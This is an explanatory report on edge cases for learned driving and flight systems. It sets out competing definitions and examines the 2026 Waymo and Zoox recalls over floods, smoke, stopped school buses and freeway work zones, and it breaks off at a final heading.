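# Edge cases in automated driving and flight: how learned systems and people handle unfamiliar situations

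## What counts as an edge case for a learned system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, within stated limits. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which companies such as Waymo and Zoox operate in American cities. Aviation has more cautious versions, such as software that guides a landing from camera images or steers an aircraft along a taxiway. These systems operate in ordinary conditions nearly all the time. An edge case, in the broad sense, is a situation at or beyond the limit of what a system's developers prepared it for. It often differs only slightly from situations the system handles well.

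Each kind of edge case is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps encountering some of them. Engineers call this the long tail. Researchers disagree on how to define an edge case. Some go by how extreme the situation is, others by how rarely it occurs or whether the training data contain it, so the same flooded street can be an edge case under one definition but not another.

### From sensors to steering

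Textbook descriptions divide a driving system into modules. The perception module uses camera images, radar echoes and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to describe the surroundings, such as the position of the lane and of a cyclist. The prediction module estimates where the cyclist and other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planning module chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and the control module turns that choice into steering and braking. An end-to-end design replaces most of these modules with one neural network, or several trained together, that takes in sensor data and produces a planned path. Many real systems probably fall between these two designs.

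Some parts of an automated driving system are learned and others are hand-written. For a hand-written part, a programmer writes a rule, such as keeping two seconds behind the car ahead. For a learned part, developers collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match them. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) observe in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that almost every perception system uses machine learning. Prediction systems usually do too. Planners vary most. Some score candidate paths with explicit rules, and others are neural networks trained to reproduce the recorded actions of expert drivers, a method called imitation learning.

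A learned part depends on its training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary driving dominates these data, so training optimises the system for routine. Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. The shift can be large, as when a car trained in a desert city meets snow, or too slight for a person to notice. The network produces an output either way. Generalisation means that the output is correct even though the situation was not in the data, and training does not guarantee it. Even in situations close to the training examples, a network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer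 right.

Developers also set a second boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times, in which a system is meant to work. Waymo, for instance, opened in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its vehicles in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The two boundaries may differ. The difficult cases are those inside the ODD, where the company has declared the system fit to drive, but where training data are thin or missing.

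### An aircraft at the edge of its envelope

Aviation has the sharpest definitions, probably because it already had the flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft may fly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, extend that idea to learned software. They treat an ODD as a region in a space of parameters. Each parameter (altitude, air temperature, the brightness of a camera image) has a range of valid values, and each data point falls into a category according to where it lies:

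- Nominal data lie in the interior of the region and are correct.
- An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its valid minimum or maximum.
- A corner case lies where the limits of several parameters meet. It is feasible if the system's intended function includes it, and infeasible if not, in which case it falls outside the ODD.
- An outlier lies outside the region.
- An inlier lies inside the region only because of an error in handling the data, such as a wrong unit.
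- A novelty lies inside the region as the developers described it, but would lie outside if they had described it properly, with at least one more parameter.

As written, the definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The intended minimum is presumably two, since all the worked examples have two parameters at their extremes.

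The examples concern a learned model for use during take-off. The model is part of what aviation engineers call a machine learning constituent, which also includes the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent has to work from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Data on take-offs from below sea level are too scarce for learning, so the developers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, and the constituent must handle lower altitudes by some other means. A take-off from below sea level is therefore within the constituent's operating range but outside the model's.

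| Flight condition | For the learned model | For the constituent around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0 or Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The last row is infeasible for a homely reason: no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet, so no aircraft stands still there.

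An inlier arises when, for example, an aircraft is at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet and a scaling error changes the altitude reading to 2,000 feet. The false reading looks like a normal take-off, so the aircraft uses a control value meant for a different altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking the reading against a second, dissimilar source. A novelty is harder to guard against. In one example, at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, both well within their ranges, the model gives the response that suits Mach 0.225 because the developers defined the region by altitude and speed alone and left out air temperature. Warmer air lowers the Mach number for a given airspeed, so the input looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. An onboard monitor may be unable to notice this, because if it could detect the missing feature, the developers would already have made that feature a parameter.

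Developers can also set the boundary in the wrong place. If the limit is Mach 0.4, for example, heavy cargo aircraft will often exceed it during take-off. Unless the developers meant to exclude these aircraft, the requirement was incomplete, and they learn this only once cargo aircraft fly with the system. They then raise the limit to Mach 0.5, and the system must handle every take-off between the two speeds, which it previously counted as an outlier.

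The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same vocabulary, but its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines an edge case as a situation in which one parameter of the ODD has a rare value, rather than an extreme one. Every take-off begins from a standstill, so Mach 0 is both an extreme speed and one of the most common. It would be an edge case under Kaakai and colleagues' definition but not under EASA's. A value in the middle of the range that almost never occurs would be an edge case only under EASA's definition.

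The EASA guidance also uses "generalisation" narrowly, to mean good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. It covers edge cases, corner cases and data from a different distribution separately, under robustness in adverse conditions. A developer who reports high accuracy on a held-out test set drawn from the same flights as the training set has therefore met only the generalisation requirement.

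None of this is law yet, but EASA is basing its rulemaking on the guidance. It opened a first proposal for three months of public consultation in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

### Definitions from the road

A street does not reduce to altitude and airspeed. Rahmani and colleagues found no unified definition of an edge case in automated driving and no numerical threshold for "rare", and ISO 21448, the safety standard that deals with unknown hazardous scenarios, does not supply one either. They start from a definition by Koopman and colleagues. An edge case, on that account, is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention if the vehicle is to deal with it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative to the fleet: the situation occurs often enough across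 a full-scale deployment to be a problem, but the designers did not capture it. (How anyone estimates such frequencies from road miles is a problem of its own.)

Vater and colleagues widened the definition to cover things that are new but not rare. Electric scooters, for example, were an edge case when they first appeared in cities, however many there were. They also distinguished edge cases from corner cases. As in aviation, an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case is a combination of conditions that may each be normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and a car ahead that brakes suddenly. This differs from the flight envelope, where a corner case needs two extremes. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, and Rahmani and colleagues cover both in their survey.

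Another approach sorts difficult situations by the level at which something is odd. At the pixel level, glare may overexpose half the image. At the domain level, the whole scene looks different, as in fog or an unfamiliar country. The object level includes an animal new to the system, the scene level covers known objects in strange places or quantities, and the scenario level covers patterns that unfold over time. Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists reflect what people find difficult and leave out what the system has learned. They point out that one published list classifies traffic jams as an anomaly, even though BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that work only in traffic jams.

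Schmidt and colleagues therefore define a corner case (their term for rare and challenging situations generally) by the training data. Let x be what the sensors record, such as a camera image, and y the correct label for it, such as a map of which pixels are road, car or pedestrian. The training data give a probability distribution P over such pairs. A new pair is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

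They then distinguish two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, something unknown appears in an otherwise familiar view. The label and the part of the image that shows the object both have a probability near zero, but the image as a whole has a probability above zero. In a covariate corner case, the entire image looks unfamiliar, so its probability P(x) is near zero, but everything in it belongs to known categories, so the label probability P(y) is above zero. Cityscapes, a collection of street images, contains neither bad weather nor aeroplanes. For a network trained on it, an aeroplane on the road is a semantic corner case and fog is a covariate one.

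No two camera images are identical, so in a literal count every new image has probability zero. This definition can separate edge cases from ordinary images only after someone chooses a way to measure closeness and a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues propose, among other methods, measuring the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation, so whether an image counts as an edge case depends partly on the network. The two types also don't cover every edge case. Suppose a billboard shows a photograph of a stop sign. That patch of the image looks like many in the training data, and "billboard" is a familiar label, but the two have never occurred together. The pair meets the general definition but fits neither type.

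Under this definition, a case stops being a corner case once it is in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues say explicitly that fog no longer counts once a network has been trained on it. Developers can use this definition to decide what data to collect, but it describes unfamiliarity rather than failure. A network can do badly on inputs it has seen, and it can generalise correctly to unfamiliar images. Kaakai and colleagues list underperformance on particular known inputs among the effects that designers must allow for. In their scheme, a flight at the speed limit remains an edge case however many such flights the training data include.

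Heidecker and colleagues worked from the model's errors instead. Roughly, their "corner case score" is the model's loss on an input (how wrong its output is), weighted by how relevant the error is to the task, so that misreading a pedestrian in the lane counts for more than misreading a cloud. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. Schmidt and colleagues object that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that the score depends on the specific model. The first objection is serious, because someone has to decide how much misreading a cyclist should count. The second seems less of a problem, because whether a situation is hard does depend on the model.

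Much of the confusion about edge cases comes from treating rare, novel, difficult and dangerous situations as the same thing. Scooters were novel at first but soon became common. A strange object lying far from the road is rare, but Rahmani and colleagues do not count it as an edge case because it gives the vehicle no problem to solve. A child running out from between parked cars creates a dangerous situation, but not a novel one. The training data may contain many such scenes, and the remedy, driving slowly past parked cars, depends more on behaviour than on recognition. A robotaxi that stops in front of a deep puddle and waits for help is in difficulty, but its passengers are probably not in danger.

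### A flooded road and a street full of smoke

Two software recalls from 2026 show how well the definitions apply on real roads. A software recall is a formal safety filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in which the remedy is a change to software or operating limits.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It ended up in a creek in San Antonio, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes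 to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the vehicles' operational design domain (ODD) without training them to handle water any differently. Waymo said it was still developing a final remedy.

The flood is clearly an edge case under Koopman and colleagues' definition, because it is uncommon on any one street, bound to happen somewhere in a fleet of that size, and in need of its own design work. People outside Waymo cannot apply the data-based definition because they do not know how much floodwater the company's training data contain. That definition may also be unsuited to this case, since Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases for perception, and this vehicle detected the water but responded to it wrongly.

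In the aviation vocabulary, the flooded lane was an outlier if Waymo had defined its ODD partly by water depth, and the vehicle should not have entered it. If the ODD was defined by mapped roads and forecast weather, the lane was what Kaakai and colleagues call a novelty, because it was inside the ODD as described but would be outside it under a better description. The interim remedy suggests the second reading, since it added restrictions based on weather and place.

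Those restrictions are still only indirectly tied to the water itself, which proved a weakness later in May. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during one afternoon rush hour, and several Waymo vehicles were stranded. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are one of several inputs to the company's weather monitoring. A flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, would again be a novelty, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a vehicle would respond to one.

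Waymo continued to handle rain mainly by suspending service. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, after several of its taxis had stalled on the streets, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The following Monday it paused service again, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times.

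On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi approached a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet closed off with cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with remote assistance, meaning that a person elsewhere advised the vehicle but did not steer it. Firefighters later put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles, described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

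Smoke is hard to classify as either a semantic or a covariate case. A plume seen from down the street is a local, possibly unknown object in a familiar view, but from inside the plume the whole image changes. The fire scene behind the smoke belongs to neither type. Schmidt and colleagues describe another group, observability cases, in which the decisive information is missing from the sensor data and the system has to infer it from context or prior knowledge. For example, a driver who sees thick smoke across a road assumes that something is burning behind it. Under Vater and colleagues' definition, very low visibility alone would make the scene an edge case. The missing cones bring it closer to a corner case, because cones would presumably have given the vehicle a usable cue.

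Zoox wrote that it had experienced no other event of this kind, but its fleet was small and the recalled software had been on the road for 58 days. If 105 vehicles met such a scene once in that time, a fleet the size of Waymo's would meet one about every other day. One event is not enough to establish a rate, so the calculation only illustrates why Koopman and colleagues tie "rare" to the size of the fleet.

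Recall filings are limited as evidence about learned systems because they describe what the vehicle did and seldom identify the component responsible. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, and both Waymo and Zoox left it blank. A vehicle that slows down but drives on through water could equally be following a hand-written rule that allows puddles at reduced speed or using a network that learned from drivers who do the same. Other Waymo filings give a little more detail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, the company blames wrong priorities among hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the fault could lie in planning, perception or both. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, it refers to features it designed to keep its vehicles from impeding priority vehicles, but engineers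 can design such a feature by writing a rule or by training a network. A recall is good evidence that a whole system met an edge case, but showing that a neural network failed to generalise takes other evidence, such as a controlled experiment on the network itself.

### Edge cases for software and for people

During the Atlanta storm, human drivers and a Waymo also faced the same flooded stretch of road. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding home in the Waymo. A trip that normally takes about 20 minutes took two and a half hours, and the vehicle got stuck three times. The second time, it drove into a flooded street at normal speed. The third time, it reached water under a bridge that was deeper in the right lane than in the left. Other cars were using the left lane "with ease", she said, but the Waymo took the right lane and stopped in the water.

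This is one passenger's account, and we can't tell from it what the sensors registered. Still, it illustrates a recurring point in the definitions, that whether a situation is an edge case depends on who or what is driving. The underpass was an edge case for the software that day but only a nuisance for the drivers in the left lane. The vehicle had to tell a shallow lane from a deep one a few feet away.

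Once the water was deep enough, the flood was an edge case for human drivers too. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the storm left multiple vehicles submerged on the Downtown Connector, the freeway through the city centre. Waymo said that only one of its vehicles in Atlanta needed recovery that day, so most of the submerged vehicles probably had human drivers.

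Whether a situation is an edge case also depends on the software version. The Zoox recall covers the software in use from 23 April, and the update of 15 July may have made the same smoke an ordinary hazard for the same vehicles. The flight-envelope table shows that the same speed and altitude can be nominal for one layer of an aircraft's design and an edge case for the layer inside it.

Situations that are hard for people can also be easier for automated systems. Human drivers get bored and stop paying attention in traffic jams, which are the only setting where some commercial systems are permitted to drive. People see poorly on an unlit country road at night, but a lidar supplies its own light and measures distances there much as it does at noon. A list of edge cases based on what people find hard would include the dark road and might well omit the right-hand lane under the bridge.

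## Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, 2025–2026

From the autumn of 2025, cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo vehicles driving past stopped school buses, even after Waymo updated its software to prevent this. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school morning, so they are common and familiar to a driving system, and the law about them is simple. A school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side, and every American state requires other traffic to stop. In Texas, this applies to drivers in both directions unless the bus is on the far side of a divided highway, according to the local newspaper Community Impact.

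### The Atlanta video

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes its path. The car stopped, then turned slightly right to clear the corner of the bus, left across its front, and left again to drive past its whole left side. It passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children clear of the bumper, while students were getting off nearby, and then passed the extended stop arm.

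A local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of the incident that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one media report, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

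Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. It added that the car drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The company also claimed that the bus was blocking a driveway, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*. The angle could well explain why the car started the manoeuvre, since the stop arm is on the far side of the bus from that street. It explains less well why the car kept going, since it drove round to the side where the arm was and presumably had both the arm and the front lights in view before it finished passing. NHTSA's description of the incident includes neither of Waymo's explanations.

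### Austin's count and the fault Waymo found

Most of the documented cases come from Austin, where cameras on the buses film passing cars. On 20 November the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that in some of the videos the vehicle slowed or stopped before driving on. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a case that the district's lawyer singled out. A Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. It then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

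The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo did have a fix. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, its engineers had been investigating a rise in the rate at which its vehicles passed buses with the stop arm out, and in October they found a cause. Its cars already had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself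 as an obstruction to the bus, or to another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

Getting out of the way is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out, but illegal when a school bus is loading children. So a change in one module caused bad behaviour through features in another that had worked acceptably until then. This may be a case of a retrained network disrupting a part of the system that nobody had changed, but Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a learned one.

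The remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus with active signals priority over getting out of the way, and it included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Waymo decided on 30 October to release the update outside its normal schedule and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, the company announced it on 5 December, and the filing, which covers 3,067 vehicles, is dated 10 December. The recall recorded the completed update and sent no new software to any car.

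### What the counts show

Press accounts give different totals for the violations, mainly because they use counts from different dates. The figures for late 2025 come from Community Impact, the recall filing and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The January figures come from Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The November 2026 entry comes from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises a later NHTSA document.

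| Date | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 in Austin | School district |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 in Austin | School district |
| Early December 2025 | 6 in Atlanta | School district |
| 10 December 2025 | 12 citations tied to the recalled fault | Waymo |
| Late January 2026 | 23 in Austin, 9 in Atlanta | School districts |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 Austin citations listed, total confidential | NHTSA |

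Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after Waymo told the school district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district took these violations as proof that the updates did not work. But at least some of them may have happened because the cars did not yet have the update. According to the recall filing, installation began on 5 November and took another 12 days to reach every car. The citations that Waymo attributed to the fault stop on 14 November, just before installation ended. If Waymo attributed them correctly, the update probably fixed that fault.

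However, the fault accounts for only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but Austin alone had counted 20 by 1 December, so at least eight of Austin's had another cause or one Waymo had not established. Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, and any violation there before the August release must have had a different cause. The October rise that prompted Waymo's engineers to investigate was also an increase from some earlier rate.

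It isn't clear that the Atlanta video shows the recalled fault either. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, the day of the video, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes one that stopped. Waymo found its case through its own monitoring and does not name the city. If the two are the same event, Waymo has given two explanations for it, that the car could not see the signals and that it yielded to the bus and then moved out of the bus's way. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different repairs.

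Austin recorded its twentieth violation on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update, and at least three more by 23 January. That is about one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks in the autumn. Excluding the school holidays narrows the gap a little. The update, or something else that changed at about the same time, seems to have reduced violations without ending them.

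### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented of the later cases happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed it from video. The account below follows its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

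East Oltorf Street has two lanes each way and a left-turn lane, with no divider, so the Texas rule applied to traffic in both directions. The morning was clear and dry. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the prompt was open, a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

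Until the agent replied, the automated system had done better than the drivers around it, because it had stopped and sent the agent the right question. The agent, whose job was to answer it, answered incorrectly. The NTSB gave no reason for the agent's answer and had not determined a probable cause. The bus may have looked small or unclear to the agent, or the agent may have seen other cars driving past and assumed the signals were off, but this is guesswork.

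The design of the exchange deserves as much attention as the agent's mistake. The agent was answering a factual question, and one wrong word was enough to set the car moving. The mistaken "No" sent it past children boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would have held up an empty car for a minute. A cautious design might have required a second check before treating the signals as off, or kept the car still for as long as its own cameras showed something like a stop arm. Waymo may have such checks in other situations, but nothing kept the car in place on this occasion.

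Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, had required Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses. It also asked what criteria the car or the remote agent uses to decide that the car may go ahead.

### One rule, many scenes

A human driver can learn the school bus rule from one sentence and apply it from any direction, but a driving system must, in succession, recognise a school bus, detect that its signals are active, work out whether the law applies from the car's position, stay stopped even if another part of the system favours moving, and start again only when the signals end. A failure at any step can cause the car to pass the stopped bus.

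How hard each step is depends on where the car is relative to the bus. From directly behind, the cameras can see the rear lights and the face of the stop arm. An oncoming car's cameras see the front of the bus, perhaps across several lanes, and the system must also determine whether the road is divided. From a side street on the right, as in Atlanta, the body of the bus may hide the arm completely. If the bus is also blocking a driveway exit, the scene resembles a common one in which a parked lorry blocks the exit and the car should edge around it. These scenes differ only in the car's position, and a person who knows the rule would hardly think of them as separate problems.

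The cases also differ in timing. In its December letter, NHTSA asked about passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading, or finishing, and about passing at any time while the stop arm is out. Whether a car should stop for the same bus at the same kerb can change within seconds, depending on lights and a stop arm that take up a small part of the image.

Waymo's November remedy mainly addressed the car's failure to stay stopped. The filing describes a change in what the car does for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm extended, which assumes the system knows the bus is active. On East Oltorf Street, the agent's answer led the system to record that the bus was not active, so a rule to stay stopped for active buses could not help. This is an inference from the two documents, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has said how the remedy and the remote answer interacted.

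Testing can miss this kind of gap. Waymo reported "successful validation" before it released the update, but did not say which scenes it used. If the car now waits in replays of all the recorded failures, that is good evidence that those failures are fixed. It is weaker evidence that the car will wait when it sees a bus from a new angle, especially if its response depends on a learned component, which may not generalise to that angle. The original fault arose when Waymo changed its prediction method, apparently without intending to change how the car responded to school buses, and a later release could disturb the same behaviour again. To be confident in a fix, a developer would need to vary the position of the bus, the state of its signals and the remote agent's answer, and to repeat the tests with every major release.

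### People pass stopped buses too

Waymo defended itself mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers. In early December it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than people at driving around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its Safety Board had looked at how often people improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Waymo did not publish the human rates or its own in the recall filing, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

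Human drivers also break the rule. Besides the five on East Oltorf Street, Blad notes that some of the other security videos show human drivers passing the bus alongside the automated cars. But these incidents can't be used to calculate how often human drivers do this. They came to light because a Waymo passed the bus, and nobody has published a matching count of the drivers who stopped at other buses on the same mornings.

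In January, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations that Waymo tied to the August fault, spread over seven weeks, come to roughly 0.9 per thousand encounters. The true rate of violations could be much higher, because "encounters" may include buses with their signals off, and a pass that no camera records doesn't lead to a citation. The Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which might reflect better driving there or just fewer cameras on its buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a proper rate.

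Even if Waymo's cars pass stopped buses less often than people do, the Austin district would still have a case, because it asked for a restriction during set hours rather than a ban. Waymo already suspends service for storms, and school hours are far easier to predict than floods. A restriction based on time also wouldn't depend on what the car recognises. But the district's hours add up to more than eight a day and include both rush hours, and if Waymo is right about human drivers, some of the replacement trips would be with drivers who pass buses more often. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused, but it did not publish the comparison it relied on, which makes the refusal harder to defend.

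An average also doesn't show that human and software errors arise differently. The five drivers on East Oltorf Street each decided separately, so correcting one would not correct the other four. The August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars, and the November update changed all of them within 12 days. A fleet is therefore quicker to correct than a population of drivers, provided the developer has found the cause.

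### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It closed its original investigation in favour of the new one. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the update complete. NHTSA now wants to find out what caused those later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

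The total number of incidents is confidential, but a minimum can be inferred from the statement that "a majority" came after the update. If NHTSA counted the 12 citations that Waymo had already tied to the fault, at least 13 incidents must have come after the update. That is more than the two school districts had reported by late January, so either the violations continued into the spring or NHTSA had cases that the districts did not. The update did not necessarily make matters worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterward was much longer, so most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the weekly rate fell.

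Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, the later changes may have succeeded where the November update failed. But the period includes the summer holidays, and violations don't always lead to citations. The first case in Waymo's own chronology, in which the car slowed to 5 mph, never led to one. The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two further recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

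## Closed lanes, hand signals and dead traffic lights

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026, both concerning roads where the usual markings or signals temporarily did not apply. On a freeway, the painted lines may show an open lane that a road crew has closed with cones. At an intersection, a police officer may hold cars back by hand, whatever the traffic lights show. A power cut creates a similar problem by leaving the lights dark, as one did across much of San Francisco in December 2025.

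Drivers meet closed lanes, hand signals and dead traffic lights fairly often. CarPro's *NHTSA to driverless cars get out of the way* reports that NHTSA, in a letter about driverless cars, said emergency scenes are part of everyday driving and companies can't leave them for later as rare edge cases. These situations are difficult because the car has to let a temporary instruction, such as a few cones or a raised hand, override a permanent one.

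### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could have known about them. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles able to use freeways without a driver. This chronology comes from the amended version of Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, dated 2 July.

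Waymo's stated cause is that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. The chronology gives both explanations for the Bay Area, also joined by "and/or", but for Phoenix it gives only the failure to recognise the signs.

The phrase looks evasive, but the two causes can be hard to separate even for engineers with full access to the data. Suppose a planner adds up penalties for each possible path and takes the path with the lowest total. Traffic is merging untidily next to the car, so staying in the lane carries a penalty of 30 for the risk of a collision. On the other side of the cones is an empty lane. Driving into a work zone carries a penalty of 100, but the perception module is only 20% confident that this is a work zone, so the planner counts a penalty of 20. The car steers between the cones. In general, it enters the zone whenever

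p × W < H,

where p is the confidence that the zone is real, W the penalty for entering one, and H the penalty for staying among the other hazards. Developers could have kept this car out by raising p above 0.3 or by raising W above 150. It is equally true that the car failed to recognise the zone and that it gave the wrong hazard priority. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such things, and it may work quite differently.

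One passenger's account fits the idea of a car escaping from a crowded merge. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade describes riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when the lanes began to merge and "one lane was gone". He said the car sped up past construction signs and lights, with police chasing it, and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. He could not see the planner's calculations, and CBS News does not say whether his car was one of the seven from 18 May.

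Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising freeway work zones, which raised p in the example, and made them give those zones more weight against other hazards, which raised W. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone, which limits the harm if the car has failed to recognise the zone or given it too little weight. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more once a car had entered one.

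Making the penalty enormous would also have been dangerous, because cones don't always mark a closed lane. Some fall off lorries, and crews leave others stacked on the shoulder. A car that treated every cone as a closed lane would brake or swerve for no reason at freeway speed.

### How well vision models see roadworks

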